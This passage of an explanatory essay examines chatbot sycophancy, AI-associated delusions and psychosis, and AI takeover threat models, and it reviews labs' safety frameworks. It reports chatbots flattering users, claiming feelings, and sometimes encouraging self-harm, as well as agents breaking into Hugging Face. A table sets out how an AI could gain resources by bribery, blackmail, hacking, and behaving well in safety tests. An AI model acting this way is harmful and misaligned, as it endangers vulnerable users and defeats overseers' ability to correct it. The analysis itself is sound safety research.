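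The people without AI got 15 minutes of practice that the others didn't, which is a more likely explanation for the result than 15 minutes with a chatbot erasing a skill learned at school. For students, the missed practice would add up. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practiced mathematics with GPT-4 or had no access to it. The students with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without it. According to Liu and colleagues, a version of the chatbot designed as a tutor caused less harm.

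Some better-known findings are weaker. In a widely reported 2025 experiment at MIT, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with and without ChatGPT. It had 54 participants, but only 18 returned for the final session, in which some had to write without the chatbot. In another study that year, doctors in Poland found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies they did without AI after their clinics started using it. The detection rate fell from 28% to 22%, but the researchers did not assign patients or clinics at random, so other changes may have contributed.

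If the colonoscopy result holds up, it is more worrying than people forgetting how to navigate by the stars, because patients still need doctors to spot growths when the software fails. None of these studies tested whether people become worse at judging right and wrong or deciding what they want, which would matter more for control than becoming worse at fractions.

### The older belief in controlling machines

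Some people come to believe that a machine is controlling their thoughts, and this happened long before computers existed. In 1810 John Haslam, the apothecary at London's Bethlem Hospital, published a book about his patient James Tilly Matthews, a former tea merchant. Matthews said that a gang hidden near the hospital was attacking him with a device called the Air Loom, which used gases and magnetism to affect him from a distance. He said the gang could lock his tongue to stop him from speaking, and could lift an idea into his brain, where it floated for hours like a kite.

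Haslam wrote the book partly to answer two doctors who had examined Matthews and declared him sane. While he was a patient, Matthews drew up designs for a new hospital building, and the governors were impressed enough to pay him for them.

A century later, in 1919, the Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described an "influencing machine" that several patients with schizophrenia believed was acting on them. Some believed that invisible wires ran from the machine to their beds. The details of such delusions usually come from the technology of the time. Matthews's loom drew on the new chemistry of gases and on mesmerism, and later patients have spoken of radio, satellites and implanted chips.

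Believing that a machine controls your thoughts can be terrifying, and the distress is real even though the machine does not exist. Someone whose thoughts no longer feel like their own needs an explanation, and a machine is a reasonable one. Many people can arrive at this explanation independently, so their reports are not evidence that anyone has built such a machine.

AI now appears in these beliefs too. Unlike an imagined loom, a chatbot exists and answers. According to tportal's *AI chatbotovi pod povećalom*, the London psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin points out that people with unusual beliefs used to look for confirmation in books and videos, which couldn't respond to them.

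### How a conversation can strengthen a false belief

Psychiatrists call a belief a delusion when a person holds it firmly despite clear evidence against it. People can also drift toward such beliefs gradually, and agreement from a chatbot may help them along. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that he has discovered a new law of physics. He describes it to a chatbot, which says he may be right. He assumes that it would be twice as likely to say so if the law were real, so he doubles his odds, and does the same each time it agrees:

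odds after n agreements = starting odds × 2<sup>n</sup>

He starts with odds of 1 to 99. After seven agreements the odds are 128 to 99, a probability of 56%, and after ten they are 1,024 to 99, or 91%. His arithmetic is correct, but a chatbot that would have agreed whether or not he was right has given him no evidence.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a more careful model of this process, in which the user updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user could end up confident of something false. Restricting the simulated chatbot to true statements made the problem less common but didn't eliminate it. As with the conspiracy theories, a chatbot can still agree with someone by choosing which true facts to mention.

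Long conversations can make this worse. A language model bases each reply on what came before, so after hundreds of messages about a secret mission, a reply that goes along with the mission fits the conversation better than one that questions it. Memory may carry the problem into the next conversation. If a chatbot has saved a note that its user discovered a law of physics, it may mention the discovery a week later as an established fact, and the user may take that as further confirmation.

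*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in logs shared by 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or by their families. Where the team could identify the model, most messages came from conversations with GPT-4o. About half the logs involved new scientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half involved the idea that the AI was conscious.

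The chatbots described these users or their ideas as having great significance in 37.5% of messages, and claimed or implied that they themselves had feelings or consciousness in 21.2%. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. At one user's request, a chatbot wrote a message meant to preserve its personality, which the user pasted into several conversations as a makeshift memory.

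Some of these users wrote about suicide or harming themselves, in a total of 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged this or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, but in about 10% they encouraged or assisted it. One of the 19 people died by suicide during a conversation with a chatbot.

These logs show what severe cases look like but not what caused them, because the team had no logs from unharmed users, who may get just as much praise. The team also counted restating what the user had said as sycophancy, which good therapists do.

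Newer models still show behaviors typical of these cases. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots by having them continue 677 partial conversations from 18 people who had been through such spirals.

### How many people this affects

The Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026. Reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. The group can count only people who come forward, so it doesn't know the total number of cases.

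For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Psychosis is a loss of touch with reality, often through delusions or hallucinations. The team found 28 patients whose psychotic symptoms had worsened with chatbot use, or about one in 7,700. Another 28 had delusions that involved AI but no record of using a chatbot in connection with them, so their cases are more like that of Matthews and his loom.

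The true number is probably higher, because doctors don't always ask about chatbots or write down the answer. In a similar search of Danish psychiatric records, Sidse Godske Olsen and colleagues found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

OpenAI estimates, in a figure quoted by Bergson and colleagues, that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. But about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so many of ChatGPT's users would have psychosis even if the chatbot did no harm. Bergson and colleagues say their figure of 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's, but Vanderbilt counted patients whose symptoms had worsened with chatbot use, whereas OpenAI counted users who seemed unwell for any reason.

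### Whether chatbots cause psychosis

Researchers disagree about how much of this to blame on chatbots. A chatbot might cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It might trigger or worsen an illness in someone already vulnerable. Or it might only supply the subject of a delusion that would have developed anyway, as gases and magnetism did for Matthews.

Bergson and colleagues sorted their 28 cases in a similar way. In 18 of them, the chatbot seemed to have worsened existing or emerging symptoms. In six, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. Only three appeared to involve new symptoms in a previously healthy person, and one case fitted no category.

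For 17 of the 28 patients, this was their first episode of psychosis, a much higher proportion than among patients who used AI without trouble. That could be a sign that chatbots set off new illness, but 25 had taken psychiatric medication at some point and 24 had received outpatient care, so most had already had some kind of mental health problem.

Spending all night with a chatbot may also be an early symptom of mania rather than a cause, since people becoming manic often sleep little and talk a great deal. It could then make the mania worse, because lack of sleep can set off mania. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbot safety, describes some users drifting toward delusions over days or weeks, and lists lost sleep and withdrawal from other people among the less obvious harms. A chatbot could contribute to lost sleep and withdrawal even if everything it said were true.

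Individual cases tend to have several causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. Drugs had brought on the episode, and a chatbot had then supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin considered the chatbot one factor among several and not the main cause.

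Morrin has also reviewed 20 media reports of what journalists call "AI psychosis". He thinks chatbots can reinforce delusions in vulnerable people, but says it isn't clear whether they can cause psychosis in anyone else. He prefers the term "AI-associated delusions" because the reports don't show other symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, says the evidence can't even establish that chatbots make psychosis worse.

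That fairly describes what case reports can prove, but the most likely explanation for many of these cases is still that the chatbot made symptoms worse. In the logs, chatbots endorse delusions; in experiments, flattering chatbots make healthy people surer of themselves; and the doctors at Vanderbilt most often saw symptoms grow stronger. There is much less evidence that a chatbot can make someone ill who was never at risk. To find out, researchers would have to follow people from before they became unwell and compare their chat logs with those of people who stayed healthy.

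Even if chatbots cause some of these illnesses, nobody was using them to instill a particular belief. One user became convinced of a theory of physics and another of a divine calling, and each belief developed as the user and the chatbot exchanged ideas. The conspiracy experiments show that a chatbot can move people somewhat toward a false belief that someone else has chosen. Nobody knows whether months of flattery could turn such a partial belief into a delusion in a vulnerable person.

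## How much influence over people an AI takeover would need

An AI might not need to control what people think in order to dominate humanity. Dictators, gangsters and companies have gained power over millions of people without controlling anyone's mind. They gave people reasons to obey, or took what they wanted without asking. So the fact that nobody can write a belief into a brain or force one in through the senses is less reassuring than it would be if a takeover required mind control.

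In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain so much power that people could no longer correct them or switch them off. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven abilities that could help an AI escape human control. They include persuasion, deception and working out what people believe, but also long-term planning, awareness of its own situation, evading oversight and making copies of itself.

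### What an AI would need from people

An AI runs on computers that people own, power and repair, so at first it would depend on those people. It would need access to equipment, money, labor, permission to act, and inaction from anyone who could stop it. The table gives an example of how it might get each one.

| Need | By payment | By deception | By threats | By breaking into computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
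| Access | Bribe an employee | Pose as a technician who needs a password | Blackmail an administrator | Exploit a software flaw |
| Money | Invest what it earns from freelance work | Run a fake charity | Demand a ransom | Empty an account |
| Labor | Hire people online | Invent an employer | Blackmail someone into doing a job | Run copies of itself on stolen machines |
| Permission | Pay lobbyists | Behave well in safety tests | Threaten an official | Forge an approval |
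| Inaction | Pay a guard to look away | Make an attack look like a routine fault | Threaten a power grid | Switch off an alarm |

Human criminals already do most of these things, and none of them requires mind control. A blackmailed administrator is like the cashier at gunpoint, who opens the till and then calls the police. An AI could also sometimes avoid dealing with people at all. OpenAI agents did this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* covers the break-in.

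Money may be the easiest thing for an AI to get from people. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, which asked its audience for money to rent a server and ended up with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. Its human creator helped it, so the case is weak evidence that an AI could raise and spend that much alone, but the donors knew they were giving to a machine.

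Human labor would be harder for an AI to do without. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that even AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if they quickly came to rival it in numbers and resources. Copies of an AI could do most office work, but people would still have to mine copper and repair power stations. Until robots could do that work, an AI that attacked people would destroy its own electricity supply.

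A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked what an AI that was brilliant at persuasion, but unable to run civilization without humans, would do with its power. Another replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots, and take over once it no longer needed people. This plan depends mainly on people's permission, which an AI might get by being useful and well behaved for years.

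### Influencing a few well-placed people

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described six "superpowers" that could help an AI take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists them as improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Some can substitute for others. For example, an AI with plenty of money could hire researchers it could not otherwise persuade to help.

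In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI would manipulate people mostly in the early stages, to win support or escape human control while pretending to be harmless. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it far exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. A chatbot that beats champion debaters by writing longer replies falls far short of that standard.

An AI might need much less influence if it could find the right helpers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity, think a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough. The book's website, in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, says an AI could pay, blackmail, trick or ask people for help, and compares the AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The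 comparison slightly overstates the AI's position, because those bosses already had loyal gangs outside.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that flattered them. If a chatbot could win such loyalty without trying, they argue, a clever AI could do far more on purpose. However, asking a company to bring back a product carries almost no risk, whereas someone who helps an AI break the law could go to prison. One LessWrong commenter also wrote that the people who seem most attached to chatbots are rarely the young engineers and security experts who would be most useful to an AI. This was only a personal impression, but an AI would gain little from the attachment of people who have no access to anything important.

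*Slightly super persuasion will do*, a LessWrong essay, suggests that an AI could back several ambitious people at once and concentrate on whoever made progress. Its most obvious targets would be the heads of AI companies, whose models write software that runs almost everywhere and talk to almost a billion people. The essay predicts that these leaders would readily believe their own creation is benevolent. A company head who believed a model was safe wouldn't necessarily obey it, but might give it more access and fewer checks, which could be enough for a takeover.

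The success rate an AI needs depends on how many people it can approach. Suppose it needs one helper with a certain kind of access, and each person it asks has a probability p of agreeing. If n people decide independently, then:

chance that at least one agrees = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If one person in 100 would agree to help an AI, asking 300 people gives it a 95% chance of finding a helper. If only one in 1,000 would agree, the AI has to ask about 3,000 people for the same chance. Email fraud works the same way, and an AI can hold thousands of conversations at once.

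However, people who work together don't decide independently, because one of them may warn the rest. Suppose the AI asks people one at a time, each has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 5% chance of reporting the AI, and the first report ends the attempt. The chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is at most one in six, however many people the AI asks. Its chances are even worse if it needs several particular people. If a plan requires three specific officials, each with a 10% chance of agreeing, it will work about once in 1,000 attempts.

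People are less likely to report an AI that has deceived them, because a courier paid to collect a parcel has no reason to call the police. The AI could also mislead people while working as their assistant. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 108 people worked for half an hour on realistic tasks involving 40,000 words of documents, with $30 at stake. An AI trying to sabotage their work raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. Nobody can read 40,000 words in half an hour, so the participants probably had little choice but to trust the AI. A minister with a long briefing and a meeting in ten minutes may be in much the same position.

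### Handing over decisions gradually

People might also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests fairly well partly because they can't work without people. Workers can strike, consumers can buy elsewhere, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work instead, people would lose this leverage, even if every AI did what its owner asked.

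Kulveit and colleagues begin with the economy, where most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and for more than a century about 60% of output has gone to pay workers. If companies no longer needed workers, wages would shrink, and businesses would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

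Competition would drive the change. Suppose one shipping firm has a manager approve every contract and another lets an AI sign them in seconds. If the AI's decisions are good enough, the second firm wins customers, and the first has to copy it or close. Nobody at either firm has lost control of their mind, and handing over the contracts may be a sensible decision for the company. Students who expect AI to take over a profession may also stop training for it, which would leave fewer people able to check the AI's work.

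Changes in one part of society could then weaken the others. Companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A government funded by taxes from those companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain comfortable while losing any real say over the future, or might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems could outbid them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

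AI persuasion could speed up the process, for example by making it harder for people to organize against it. The dependence of people who already ask a chatbot how to run their lives could speed it up too. But the argument doesn't require either. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of outcome "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so much for important decisions that they no longer control the results. In "active" loss of control, the AI itself undermines human control.

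The weakest step in the argument is from losing economic importance to losing political power. Retired people do little paid work, but they have a lot of influence in many democracies because they vote. Oil is a rough comparison, because it can fund a government that needs little from its citizens. Several oil-rich monarchies give their people few political rights, while Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens, though even Norway still needs its citizens to work.

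The timing is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios including this one, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption of such accounts. If progress stalled, or came in bursts with long gaps, people would have more time to notice what they were losing and change the rules.

### Institutions, rivals and small effects

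Institutions make it hard to gain power through a few individuals. A bank may require two signatures for a large transfer, courts can overturn a minister's decision, and a board can dismiss a chief executive who starts behaving strangely. *Slightly super persuasion will do* reports a version of this objection from a friend of its author, that people compete so hard for power that little is left for an outsider to take. Society also adapts when someone finds a new trick, while software stays vulnerable until somebody fixes it.

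The essay replies that Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler all took over countries that had institutions. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could wait too. These examples show that institutions sometimes fail, but not that anyone can make them fail at a chosen time. For each successful dictator, many people with similar ambitions ended up in prison or obscurity. An AI would also risk discovery with each attempt, and people might shut it down after the first failure.

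The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom expected a superintelligent AI to be to a human as a human is to a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant compared with a mouse, much larger but not in charge of it. This is a fair objection to the idea that a clever enough AI must win, but an AI that could hack, trade and invent better than people could still win even if intelligence doesn't generally bring power.

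Competition from other AIs should also help. A politician who hears one chatbot's case for a policy can ask another for the case against it, and a bank can use its own AI to look for fraud. If everyone gets access to a persuasive AI, power might even spread more evenly. But an official in a long private conversation with one assistant may not think to ask another, and AIs built in similar ways may share the same faults. Competition can't prevent gradual disempowerment, because competition pushes the shipping firm to let an AI sign its contracts.

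The measured effects of AI persuasion outside the laboratory are small, as in the eight-week experiment with covert argument. Bengio and colleagues report that AI generates only about 1% of the content that social media platforms flag as misleading. They suggest that the effects are small because of the cost of reaching people, and because people are more careful about changing their minds when a mistake would have consequences for them.

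These results are good evidence against an AI soon winning over whole populations by argument. They are much weaker evidence against an AI that needs to persuade only one administrator, because the average effect can be close to zero even if a few people do exactly what the AI wants. No experiment has tested whether an AI could get someone with access to a dangerous laboratory to misuse it. Small persuasive effects also don't protect against gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions because the AI makes them well and cheaply.

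### How safety frameworks rank manipulation

The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, treats manipulation mainly as something that people do with AI. Bengio and colleagues call such manipulation in the real world "documented but not yet widespread". They discuss loss of control separately, and judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities for it. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, more than half a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. They also stress that the danger of losing control depends on what people connect an AI to and what they authorize it to do. An AI that can open bank accounts and rent servers needs less help from people than a customer service chatbot.

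AI companies publish frameworks that list the abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that severe harm can reasonably be expected. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says research on the subject is at an early stage.

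Google DeepMind recommends protecting a model that reaches its manipulation threshold against theft about as strongly as one that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and less strongly than one that could automate AI research. It argues that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. That is reasonable for a propaganda campaign, which people have weeks to notice and answer, but less so for a single conversation with a system administrator. The manipulation threshold is also about people misusing the model. A separate threshold covers AI that might undermine human control by itself. It is based on whether the model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight, with no mention of persuasion.

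OpenAI has changed its position on persuasion more than once. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI autonomy. A model at the highest level of concern could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. That is close to the hypnotic level of persuasion, and no AI has come near it.

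The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas of risk and leaves out persuasion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for tracking a risk, including that the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet the criteria, and that it would handle it through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company seemed to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to provide part of the answer but thought OpenAI should still track the risk.

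Manipulation has since returned in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which also covers loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). The article, which cites the Financial Times, also reports that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July 2026 and divided the work among other teams. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In October, OpenAI changed its rules for model behavior to include human agency among five core values and to have models help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

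Other developers' models get similar tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports successful persuasion rates of 82 to 99% for eight leading models. But it counts any significant shift in opinion as success, and its definition of persuasion includes changing the opinions of other AI models, so a high rate doesn't mean a model could get a person to do something dangerous.

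Tests like these examine one model at a time, which makes sense if the worry is a single AI that is unusually good at manipulating people. They would be much less likely to detect gradual disempowerment, because thousands of companies and governments could hand over their decisions to models that had each passed every test.
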